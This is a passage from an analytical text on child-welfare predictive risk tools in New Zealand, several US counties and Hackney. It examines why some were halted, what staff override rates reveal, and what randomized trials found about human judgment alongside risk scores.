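In 2012 a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who later led the work on Allegheny County's tool, published a model for New Zealand children whose families received welfare benefits. It used 132 variables, according to *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022). Most described the child's caregiver and the caregiver's partner, including their criminal records and time on unemployment benefit. The model predicted whether officials would confirm that someone had maltreated the child by age five. It ranked children about as accurately as version 2 of Allegheny County's tool.

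The Ministry of Social Development then planned to test predictive scores on all of the roughly 60,000 babies born in 2015 and check two years later which had come to the authorities' attention. In November 2014 officials sent a briefing to the new minister, Anne Tolley, asking her only to note their progress. She wrote on it "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" and ordered them to stop. The ministry withdrew its application for ethical approval, but the public did not hear about any of this until July 2015.

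Tolley wrongly thought officials intended to watch high-risk children for two years without helping them. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, all children would have received the normal services, and agencies would have acted on reports as usual. Tim Dare, who had reviewed the model's ethics, accused Tolley of "inflammatory rhetoric". But the ministry had acknowledged in its application that the plan had an ethical problem, because researchers would have known which babies had high scores and offered them nothing extra.

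In interviews in 2021, Tolley gave reasons closer to the argument for not using the tools. She thought bureaucrats or academics had developed the model without really understanding "what's happening on the ground", and she wondered how an official would explain a visit to a family with a high score. She also said she could have named the ten families in her district that most concerned the ministry, but this is a weak argument against a model because a politician's private list is even harder to check.

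Tolley's stated reasons did not include social workers' discretion. The newborn study gave social workers no decisions to make, but the ministry was also writing guidelines for using scores to sort cases, and Tolley stopped that work too. Brendan Boyle, the ministry's chief executive at the time, later said that agencies have to win professionals' support. His staff had struggled to interest social workers in a "background risk indicator", and had more success when they talked about directing scarce help to the right families.

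The government turned to teams of officials from several ministries, who would pool what they knew about families. It also continued some research on the model, in which social workers tried out scores in a simulated call center. The official report concluded that the scores could improve decisions. But the model referred more Māori children than existing practice did, and officials did not know why, according to Vine's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017). Emily Keddell, a social work professor at Otago, had warned that the original model would probably refer more Māori children. By October 2017 the government had not decided to use a model.

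### Predicting the worst cases

Los Angeles County and Illinois tried to predict serious harm to children, which should have answered the objection about predicting officials' behavior, but their models produced too many false alarms.

Los Angeles worked with the software company SAS on Project AURA, which scored the likelihood of a "tragic outcome". In a pilot completed in October 2014, AURA correctly identified 171 children and wrongly flagged 3,829 others, according to Nash (2017), in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety*. Only about 4 percent of its warnings were right. Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, wrote that so many false alarms could overwhelm the system, and objected that SAS kept the model's workings secret.

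The county dropped AURA during testing, as the advocacy group NCCPR (2022) notes, so frontline staff never had to work with it. Nash did not give their discretion as a reason for the decision, although he reported a general fear that caseworkers would trust predictive models blindly. The county continued with Structured Decision Making, a set of assessments that caseworkers complete themselves. One assessment produces a risk level, which staff can override.

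AURA's results were poor partly because child deaths and severe injuries are rare, so even a fairly good model will mostly flag children who never suffer either. Removal to foster care is much more common, and the model that Los Angeles introduced in 2021 predicts that instead. Of the children it would have placed in the top tenth for risk, 56.9 percent entered foster care within two years. The newer model may be better built, but its target is also easier to predict. Developers therefore have to choose between predicting severe harm, which matters more, and predicting removal, for which more of the warnings will be right.

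Illinois bought a system called Rapid Safety Feedback from Eckerd Connects, a Florida nonprofit, and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. The system gave each child reported to the state's hotline a score from 1 to 100 for the child's chance of dying or being severely injured within two years. George Sheldon, who became director of the state's child-welfare department in 2015, made the $366,000 program central to his reforms.

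Illinois's predictive analytics program gave more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher, including 369 at 100 percent, according to Sunshine State News' *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (2017), which relays a *Chicago Tribune* investigation. But it had not given a high score to Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who died in April 2017 after at least ten abuse investigations. Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, ended the program in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

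The alerts had gone directly to caseworkers who had no training in the system, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017). Caseworkers said the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed them. In Eckerd Connects' *Response to Chicago Tribune Story*, a spokesperson said the company recommends giving scores to experienced professionals trained on the model, who can then review a case with the frontline worker. The spokesperson also said a score showed how closely a child matched past cases, not how likely the child was to die. Caseworkers would have had little way to know this from the alerts, which gave a probability of death or injury.

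This arrangement could easily have turned caseworkers into moral crumple zones. They could not give urgent attention to thousands of children, but any caseworker who set aside an alert would have looked negligent if the child died. In the dispute that followed, Eckerd blamed errors in the state's data, and Walker blamed the predictions. Route Fifty found fault with both sides.

Walker said she stopped using the model because of its accuracy, not because caseworkers lacked control. She replaced the scores with a review by 15 staff members and three supervisors, who used case-review training from Eckerd to go through about 2,700 cases of families receiving services at home. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the department also considered asking for a change in the law so that it could keep records of unproven allegations. People who oppose these models because of surveillance would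 see that change as a step backward.

### California, Oregon and Hackney

California spent $195,273 on a two-year grant to develop a model with a team led by Emily Putnam-Hornstein, another developer of Allegheny County's tool. The model estimated the chance that a child would be reported more than once in two years, according to Government Technology. The state wanted to give social workers better information when they first took a call, but the model never got beyond research. The state's social services department later said it had stopped after exploring how the tool might affect racial equity, and did not mention staff discretion. The decision left in place Structured Decision Making, which all 58 counties were already using in 2017.

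Oregon's hotline workers used a score from the Safety at Screening Tool, which the state introduced in 2018 and which was inspired by Allegheny County's tool. It predicted whether a child would enter foster care or be the subject of a future investigation. To guard against bias, the designers used only child-welfare records and added a "fairness correction" for race, according to *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022).

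On May 19, 2022, the department told staff by email that they would stop using the tool at the end of June, to reduce disparities in who gets investigated. Three weeks earlier, the Associated Press had published its investigation of Allegheny County's tool, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon then asked the department about racial bias. A spokesman, Jake Sunderland, said officials had long been considering a new screening process. He would not say which disparities had influenced them, so outsiders could not tell whether the tool had made disparities worse or had failed to reduce them.

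Oregon's hotline workers made their own decisions and only consulted the score. Allegheny County defends its tool on the grounds that its workers do the same, but Oregon's stated reason for stopping was unrelated to how much discretion its staff had.

Oregon replaced the tool with Structured Decision Making, which has drawn similar criticism in Los Angeles. Nash found that many caseworkers there thought its secret weightings were unfair to poor families. Several told him that they mostly filled in the forms to document decisions they had already made, which means the tool had little influence, good or bad, on those decisions.

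The London borough of Hackney tried to find families even earlier. Its Early Help Profiling System, from the company Xantura, combined data from several agencies and gave professionals risk profiles of families. Community Care reported that the council hoped to offer some families support before they had dealt with any agency. Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* reported that the council did not tell residents it was using their data this way.

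The council ended the pilot in 2019. A spokesperson said the pilot had not produced the expected benefits and the available data was limited, according to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019). The council had tested the system alongside its existing methods, so it did not need to replace the system.

### Places that went ahead

After AURA, Los Angeles introduced a new predictive model in three offices in August 2021 and had extended it to all its regional offices by June 2026. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the model's developers, overstates the model's accuracy. It says the model classified 83 percent of test cases correctly, but that figure comes from the same kind of ranking test that Allegheny County's developers used.

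Los Angeles uses the score only after the hotline has decided to investigate. If a family scores in the top tenth and has a child aged 10 or younger, the investigator gets more supervision. Since July 2025 some offices have also used low scores to find investigations they might not need. To be flagged, a report must also meet other conditions, such as having no current allegation of physical or sexual abuse. In the first five months, the three pilot offices flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations.

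Staff then read the hotline's notes, check the family's history and sometimes call people who know the family, before a group decides whether to close the report. All three offices found that the flag sometimes appeared on neglect reports that clearly needed an investigation, typically because the family had little history in the records and so received a low score. This resembles the problem of the second father, but here the reviewers could catch the error because they had the caller's story as well as the score, and up to five days to review the report. Reviewers can therefore correct some errors caused by sparse records, provided that someone has called the hotline.

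In 2022, Douglas County, Colorado, was using a tool modeled on or similar to Allegheny County's, and Larimer County, also in Colorado, was testing another. Douglas County said it would share scores with families who asked. Larimer County planned to share them if it adopted its tool, and Thad Paul, a manager there, said that withholding them would be unethical. A parent who knows the score can at least dispute it, but sharing the score doesn't fill in missing records.

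The federal government now wants more places to use predictive models in child welfare. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), promotes them as a way to make decisions more accurate and consistent. In May 2026, ACF announced $6 million for pilots (ACF, 2026), and Nebraska is among the states that won a grant. A federal official told StateScoop that the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making". According to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), an internal report from the agency concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks but cautioned that the tools cannot substitute for a strong workforce.

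### Screening without a score

Like Dare and Gambrill, other defenders of the tools compare them with ordinary screening rather than with an ideal. Black children in the United States are 88 percent more likely than white children to be the subject of an investigation, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies suggesting that doctors more readily report possible abuse when the child is Black. Abandoning a model leaves these biases in place. However, critics can cite the same studies, because a doctor's biased report becomes part of the records that a model learns from.

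Unaided screeners also miss dangerous cases. Between 2010 and 2014, Allegheny County received 18 calls about children who later died or suffered grave injuries from parental maltreatment. Screeners had closed eight of those calls without an investigation, according to *Can an Algorithm* (2018). The outcomes here are actual harm to children, not decisions by officials, but the figures do not show that a score would have saved any of the eight children. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that the screeners had plenty of data but little guidance on how to use it, and almost never learned what happened to the families, so they had little chance to improve.

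The evidence on race is mixed. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that Allegheny County's tool reduced the gap between Black and white families' screening rates by 19 percent. An earlier analysis by the developers had found no significant effect, and the Carnegie Mellon team found no change in the percentage of Black families investigated. None of these results is evidence that the tool, as staff used it, widened the gap. That weakens the claim that biased records must lead to more biased decisions.

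The defenders' reply is strongest for hotlines, where somebody has to decide about each call with or without a score. It is much weaker for New Zealand's newborns or for Hackney families who had never dealt with an agency, because no official was making a decision about them that a score could improve. Even Aron Shlonsky, a social work professor who supported the New Zealand study, warned that prediction would be "in vain" without effective services.

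### Is stopping a tool a form of accountability?

Few of the officials who halted these systems gave much of an explanation. Answerability requires one, so a halt alone falls short of the responsibility that Green wants senior officials to take, even though only they can halt a system.

Los Angeles came closest. After 11-year-old Yonatan A. died in August 2016, the county's elected supervisors ordered the report in which Nash published AURA's error counts. The report also covered Structured Decision Making, which had rated Yonatan's family as high-risk in four investigations. Nash found that the department had no clear policy for cases with a high score but an unfounded allegation. He recommended holding deputy directors and regional managers, rather than caseworkers, accountable for how staff used the tool.

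Oregon's department gave a reason but refused to share the evidence behind it. In Illinois, Walker explained her decision bluntly, but she was ending the program of her predecessor, Sheldon, who had already left for a job in Miami. State inspectors found that he and the department had committed mismanagement by treating the Eckerd deal as a grant to avoid competitive bidding rules. Their finding concerned how the department bought the system and did not address the thousands of alarming scores the system sent to caseworkers.

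Tolley, too, was rejecting a project she had inherited. She released the briefing with her handwritten notes, which was more open than most ministers are. But Jacinda Ardern, then the opposition's spokesperson for children, said that Tolley was trying to distance herself from the previous minister Paula Bennett's experiment. Ardern (2015) wrote in *Bennett’s legacy a test for Tolley* that Bennett had "been thrown under the bus by her successor".

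An official risks little by condemning a predecessor's system. Halting a system does more for accountability when the people who chose it also have to explain why they chose it and what they knew about its errors. A halt also does not by itself protect frontline staff. After Oregon stopped using the score, its hotline workers still had to decide which reports to close, and any of those decisions could go badly wrong.

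## How often staff override, and what the rate shows

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that officials depart from, and the concurrence rate is the remainder. The override rate is the simplest test of whether sign-off is only a formality, because if it were, the rate would be close to zero. Staff in Allegheny County have overridden their tool far too often for their sign-off to be a formality, but that alone does not mean they were correcting its mistakes.

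### Three counts of the same tool

Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff accepted 61 percent of the tool's automatic screen-ins, the county's term at the time for its high-risk default, and overrode the other 39 percent. The rate comes from a footnote in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

Other counts were lower. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins in a 2018 study by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cited in a 2024 review of research. The Carnegie Mellon team found that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to the Associated Press.

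| Source of the count | What it covers | Period | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| County footnote | Reports with an automatic screen-in | December 2016 to November 2018 | 39 percent |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Reports with a mandatory screen-in | Published in 2018 | About 25 percent |
| Carnegie Mellon team | Risk scores | The tool's first years | About 33 percent |

The first two rows both concern defaults, so supervisors may have become more willing to override them. But the county's two documents describe the cutoff differently, one as a score above 18 and the other as 18 or higher. The third row measures something else, because most scores carry no default. A screener who investigates a report with a score of 12, for example, has no default to follow or override. Researchers have to decide which of these scores should have led to an investigation before they can count disagreements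 with them.

The department's 2024 review gave no newer rate. The county has changed the model and the low-risk protocol since the 61 percent figure, so the current rate could be quite different.

The footnote also leaves out why staff disagreed. In about one report in ten, the county sent someone to the home before deciding whether to open a full investigation, usually because a child was under four. Closing a flagged report after a visitor found nothing wrong was a well-informed override, but closing a similar report because investigators were busy would have raised the rate just as much. A technical fault also made some scores wrong in this period, so staff may sometimes have been rejecting incorrect scores.

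### One thousand flags

Suppose a tool flags 1,000 reports for investigation, and 200 of the flags are wrong because the children are safe. Staff override 390 flags, the same share as in Allegheny County. The benefit depends on how many of the 200 wrong flags are among those 390.

| How staff choose | Wrong flags overridden | Correct flags overridden |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 78 | 312 |
| Wrong flags first | 200 | 190 |
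| Correct flags only | 0 | 390 |

Staff who override at random catch 78 of the wrong flags, or 39 percent, but they also close 312 reports about children who needed a visit. Of the 610 families they still investigate, 122 are harmless. This is the same 20 percent as before anyone reviewed the flags, so the review has reduced the number of investigations without making them more accurate.

Even if staff recognized all 200 wrong flags, they would still override 190 correct ones, because they override 390 flags in total. A high override rate can therefore be a bad sign when a tool is fairly accurate.

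More generally, if a tool produces N flags, W of them wrong, and staff override O flags, the number of wrong flags they catch (C) must lie within these limits:

max(0, O − (N − W)) ≤ C ≤ min(O, W)

In this example the limits are 0 and 200, so an override rate of 39 percent is compatible with staff catching every error or none.

A very low rate can be more informative. If staff override only 10 of the 1,000 flags, they catch at most 10 of the 200 errors, and at least 190 harmless families face an investigation. But if only five flags were wrong, 10 overrides might be plenty. Critics who cite a low rate as evidence of rubber-stamping and agencies that cite it as evidence of accuracy both need to know how often the tool is wrong. Officials may also accept flags they doubt because overriding them takes time or causes trouble.

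A single rate can also hide large differences among staff. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less-experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Suppose new staff override 10 percent of flags, senior staff override 68 percent, and each group handles half the flags. The office's overall rate would be 39 percent, but a family's chance of having a flag overridden would depend heavily on who took the call. The rate would also fall as senior staff retired, even if nobody changed how they worked.

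### Agreement without influence

Officials can agree with a score without being influenced by it. Before Allegheny County had a tool, its screeners already investigated about 75 percent of the highest-risk reports, which would have counted as concurrence with scores nobody had seen. A lot of the agreement after the launch would therefore have happened anyway. The 75 and 61 percent figures cover different groups of reports, so they don't show that agreement fell after the launch.

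This matters for the legal test in the SCHUFA case, which is whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. An official who reads a file, decides to investigate and then sees a score of 19 has agreed with the score but not drawn on it. Researchers can only find out how much officials depend on a score by comparing the officials' decisions with and without it.

The county commissioned Stanford University to make such a comparison, using about 31,000 children reported before the tool's introduction and about 34,000 reported afterward. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the tool did not increase the share of children whom staff screened in, but it seems to have changed which children they selected. After its introduction, more of the children investigated turned out to need further help, meaning that the investigator opened a case or someone reported the child again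 within two months. Investigators never see the scores, so the scores could not have swayed them.

The evaluators found no evidence that individual screeners had become more consistent. But only 11 had handled enough reports in both periods, so the evaluators could have missed any change that wasn't very large.

Defaults can influence decisions even when staff often reject them. In the 2026 version of their paper, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the screening tool reduced the gap between Black and white families' screening rates by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11 points. Most of the reduction was among high-risk reports, which usually carried the default. That pattern would be hard to explain if supervisors had ignored the default.

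The tool may not have caused all of the improvement. Rittenhouse and colleagues knew of no other change to screening that coincided with the launch, but the department's summary lists two. Screeners began making recommendations instead of only gathering information for supervisors, and the county stopped requiring home visits before screening decisions for some young children. A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the score.

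### Scores that appeared only in the morning

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied another county, a large one in the western United States that introduced a risk score in December 2021. A software limitation there let them compare staff with and without a score over the same period.

In this county, a supervisor or administrator and up to three caseworkers discuss as many as four reports in an hour. They can close a report, send it for a formal investigation or choose a less intrusive assessment. Some teams meet in the morning and others in the afternoon, but the county's case-management system could display the score only in the morning. The county told teams to treat the score as one more piece of information and set no default.

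The full data set has 129,479 records, each covering one child in one report, from October 2020 to September 2023. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score made staff less likely to investigate low-risk reports and more likely to choose the less intrusive assessment. They found that these effects were modest, did not extend to higher-risk reports, and faded with time.

The evidence for these conclusions is weaker than the size of the data set suggests. The main estimates use between 6,845 and 22,804 records and vary with the method. In one analysis, the researchers compared reports where staff used the tool with reports where they did not. With all their statistical adjustments, they estimated that using the tool lowered the screening-in rate for low-risk reports by about nine percentage points. But the person leading the meeting could choose whether to look at the score, and may have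 looked more often at certain kinds of case.

A second analysis avoided this problem by comparing reports handled with and without the tool available. In that comparison, the reduction for low-risk reports was only about four points. Staff also screened in about five points more of the reports in the second-highest risk category, which does not fit the conclusion that the score affected only lower-risk reports.

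Morning and afternoon teams differed in other ways too. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was about 11 for both. The teams saw somewhat different reports, partly because schools and doctors tend to call at different times of day. The usual way to account for such differences is a difference-in-differences design, which would measure how the gap between the teams changed after the launch. The paper's abstract says the researchers used this design, but its discussion of limitations says unreliable timestamps made the design "impossible to implement", because nobody could tell which reports from before the launch had gone to morning teams.

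Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether the score's colors affected staff decisions. The screen showed each report's risk category, from very low to very high, in a color from green to red. Reports just below and just above a boundary have almost the same predicted risk, so a jump in investigations at the boundary is probably a response to the label. They found no effect at most boundaries, but where orange turned to red, staff screened in more reports and sent more for formal investigation. This is a small sign that staff treated the color as an instruction, even though the county had deliberately avoided giving one.

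The claim that the effects faded is the hardest to assess, because none of the paper's tables shows the decline. Haim and Vaithianathan report that staff consulted the tool more often over time, and they suggest several explanations for the weaker effects. Staff may have begun to ignore the score even when they looked at it. They may have learned what the tool tended to pick out and started applying the same reasoning to every report, including those in the afternoon. Or the model may have become less accurate as people's behavior changed after the pandemic.

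A small difference between morning and afternoon decisions could mean that staff were disregarding the score and had kept their independence. It could also mean that they had absorbed the model's reasoning and were applying it in the afternoon as well, in which case the small difference would hide a strong influence.

### Randomized trials

Random assignment avoids most of these problems, because chance decides who sees a score. Douglas County, Colorado, introduced its tool in February 2019 through a year-long randomized trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), also from the Centre, describes an earlier analysis of the county's past child welfare reports, which found that staff were closing many of the highest-scoring reports and investigating many of the lowest-scoring ones.

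The county randomly gave some screening teams access to the score. These teams discussed each report first, then considered the score before making their final decision. The score worked like Allegheny County's. A child with a score of 20 had about a 35 percent chance of removal within two years, compared with less than 5 percent for a child with a score below 9.

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published an analysis of the trial in 2025. They also co-wrote *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the result. Teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to close low-risk ones. Staff may have worried more about missing an abused child than about investigating a harmless family. According to the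 Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the trial's researchers also estimated that the tool cut the time spent on each report by about 5 percent.

Transcripts of meetings from the tool's early period are consistent with this. They cover 207 reports, only some of which went to teams with scores. Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports where a high score changed the decision.

Staff had already reached a view before they saw the score, which probably helped them stay independent. One of the remedies that Green wants agencies to test uses the same order.

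Scores had larger effects in Northampton County, where Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran a randomized evaluation covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026). Supervisors who received a score along with the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while little changed for lower-risk children. The score also reduced later reports of maltreatment. These supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer attention, and a score may be better suited to that task than to a yes-or-no decision on a new report.

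A score can also affect staff without making them agree with it. In a trial with 4,681 observations, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*) found that access to a score reduced hospital visits related to maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the score may have freed screeners to concentrate on other important details of the allegation. If so, a useful score could lead to more overrides, because staff would notice more of what the model had missed.

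### Weak influence and blame

Allegheny County's staff rejected almost four in ten of the high-risk defaults, and scores changed few decisions in Douglas County. The strongest form of the claim, that staff simply approve whatever the algorithm recommends, therefore does not fit either county.

This makes it harder to argue that the staff were moral crumple zones, because that argument requires a failure of the system. If a team in Douglas County decides to close a report, glances at a low score and closes the report as planned, the score has not caused the decision. If a child is later injured, that may still be no one's fault, or the fault of an agency that gave the team too little time, but the team would not be taking the blame for the software.

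A small average effect can still involve many families. Allegheny County's staff make roughly 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year, according to the Associated Press. If a score changed one decision in a hundred at a hotline of that size, it would change about 150 a year. Some of those changes would be mistakes, and an official who made one could be blamed for the model's error even though colleagues mostly ignored the score.

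The findings may also not apply to a benefits office. Teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on a report, about as long as Imran had for each file. But unlike him, they had the caller's account, could talk the case over with one another, and had no default to undo. A trial in which staff see a score after forming their own opinion is poor evidence about an officer who sees little except the score.

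Some agencies will see a tool's weak influence as a problem to fix. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a purely advisory tool may have no effect, and that a tool with more effect may need a rule behind it. They suggest a presumption that staff will investigate every high-risk report unless the team overrides the presumption and gives its reasons. Allegheny County already has a default of this kind. A stronger one would probably raise the concurrence rate. It would also make staff more dependent on a score they cannot correct, while leaving their names on the decisions.

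## Whether staff can tell when a score is wrong

An override rate does not show how many of the rejected scores were wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County let researchers find out. Until February 2019, the screening program sometimes used a zero where the county's records held a different number, so screeners saw some incorrect scores. They did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records.

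### Incorrect scores in Allegheny County

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have produced. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those where staff had no choice. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so. The study is not fully independent of the tool, because Chouldechova was lead author of a 2018 paper on developing, testing and deploying it.

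The clearest test comes from reports labeled "mandatory", which staff could close only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66 percent of all reports with this label, and 57 percent of those that carried it only because of the fault. They were better than chance at picking out the false labels, but most of these still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, since a family whose correct score was 17 had only just missed the cutoff.

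Staff did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the others. When a family's correct score called for the mandatory label, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

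The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Investigators never see the scores. Among the investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case in more than half of those where that score was too low and in 15 percent of the rest.

But in this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the model's own correct calculation. When several earlier reports are counted as zero, staff can make up for the mistake fairly easily, because a screener who has just read about those reports will be worried whatever the score is. The study does not test whether staff can recognize a correctly calculated score that misjudges a family, such as a low score for a father whose drinking problem appears in no public record.

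The screeners may not have noticed any mistakes. They would have produced the same results by forming a view from the call and the records and paying little attention to the score. The family is equally well served either way. But if staff avoided the errors by relying on their own reading of the file, we can learn little from the results about officials who have no file to read.

### Experience and the direction of the error

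De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it might matter that the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. They asked whether people hired later would do as well. Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. They divided the county's 76 screeners into 11 senior staff who had worked there before and after the tool's launch, 16 junior staff who had started afterward, and 49 temporary staff.

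The study of the fault used 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018 and adjusted for the allegations, the month, the supervisor and other details. Among reports showing the same score, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a report if its score was too low than if it was correct. If the score was too high, they were less likely to screen in the report, but by less than 4 points.

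Experience made no clear difference to how staff handled the faulty scores. On reports without a mandatory label, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points for senior and temporary staff and 15 for junior staff. Junior staff coped no worse with the fault, although they generally followed the scores more closely than senior staff did. But they had experienced colleagues around them, and supervisors made the final decisions. A hotline where everyone had learned the job with a score on the screen might get different results.

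Cheng and Chouldechova suggest two reasons why staff corrected low scores more than high ones. Low scores may be easier to recognize as wrong, or staff may prefer an unnecessary investigation to a missed case. Both are plausible. A record of an earlier removal looks odd next to a score of 6, but a screener would have no such obvious clue that a score of 16 should have been 12. A screener who is unsure about a high score also has a strong reason to leave it alone, because lowering it could mean missing a case.

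Whatever the reason, sign-off protected children from falsely low scores better than it protected families from falsely high ones. A family investigated needlessly, like the Davieses, would have gained less from a human reviewer than a child in danger whose score was too low.

### Racial disparities with and without the staff

Staff also seem to have corrected for part of the racial disparity in the scores. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the Carnegie Mellon study of the county's early scores by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, compared staff decisions with those that would have resulted from the score alone.

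A summary published under the same title by the research group GroupLens (2022) gives an example of how this could happen. One worker checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and thought a prison term from ten years earlier had no bearing on the present. The worker was in effect removing from one family's score the kind of old jail record that the ACLU's audit had criticized. GroupLens does not assume that workers set out to reduce disparities.

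Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because nobody designed the tool to work without people. That is a fair objection to using the figures as evidence of the tool's effect on families, but the comparison does suit the question of what human judgment adds to a score. They compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction to study a different question, which was what a score adds to human judgment.

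Their findings favored the tool, which two of the three researchers had helped build. In their 2023 draft, the gap between Black and white families with similar reports and the same risk score was 5.9 percentage points before the launch, and the tool reduced it by 2.7 points. Among investigated reports, the gap in how often the county opened a case also fell by 5.2 points, most of the earlier difference, and the gap in removals within three months fell by 3.1 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the change to which families the screening staff sent to investigators.

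The draft's charts suggest that staff began to investigate more of the high-risk reports about white children, which would narrow the gap even if they investigated just as many Black families as before. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether those white children needed help.

The two studies are compatible. Staff using the scores produced a narrower gap than the scores alone would have, and it may also have been narrower than the gap staff would have produced without the scores.

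Cheng and Chouldechova found that the software fault was more likely to inflate white children's displayed scores than Black children's. At the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child, but the difference fell to 0.2 points when the researchers accounted for the direction of the error. Much of the apparent bias against Black families was therefore a response to risk that the displayed scores had left out. However, the "correct" scores come from historical records that may reflect racial bias, so Cheng and Chouldechova acknowledge that their method could underestimate the effect of race.

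### The Colorado trial

A harder test of staff judgment is whether children come to less harm. Grimon and Mills ran their randomized trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. They saw no score for the other households. A family kept its original assignment if someone reported it again.

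The results below come from the paper's February 2026 version, which corrects earlier versions. Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, so these did not depend on the child-protection agency's decisions.

| Outcome | Change with access to the score | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions with an injury | Down 21 percent | 6.8 percent |
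| Combined index of six kinds of hospital visit | Down 0.05 standard deviations | 4.6 percent |
| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code | Down 16 percent | 58.5 percent |

The injury result is about 3 fewer admissions per 100 children, from a baseline of about 17. This narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance, which the combined index just meets. Confirmed maltreatment is too rare in hospital records to learn much about it from a trial of this size. Together the results are encouraging, but another trial could easily find a smaller benefit.

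The findings on disparities are weaker. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had more hospital visits of these kinds than other children. Access to the score appeared to cut the differences by at least half, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but it came from an error in using the statistical software.

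Grimon and Mills also report that teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and that this gap almost disappeared when teams had the score. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

The teams investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the score, and seeing it did not shift their investigations toward children with high scores, so they did not get these results by obeying it. They still seem to have chosen better when they saw it. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 percent otherwise. Children whose reports the teams closed after seeing a score also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits afterward.

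With a score available, the teams wrote more in their notes about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. This fits the suggestion by Rittenhouse and colleagues that a score frees staff to concentrate on other details. Staff knew that the model used the family's history but not the new allegation. Their training included examples in which the score should not decide the matter. For instance, a child with no history needs an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A child with a long history does not need one if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

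### People with the tool against the tool alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the results of a hypothetical algorithm that investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. For children whom staff had investigated but this algorithm would not have, they assumed that closing the report would have done no harm, an assumption that favors the algorithm.

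Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the imagined algorithm under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Matching the algorithm on terms that favor it is a respectable result for the staff, but the paper's abstract goes further, stating that people working with the algorithm would outperform automation. The evidence is clearer that the algorithm alone would have investigated considerably more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did.

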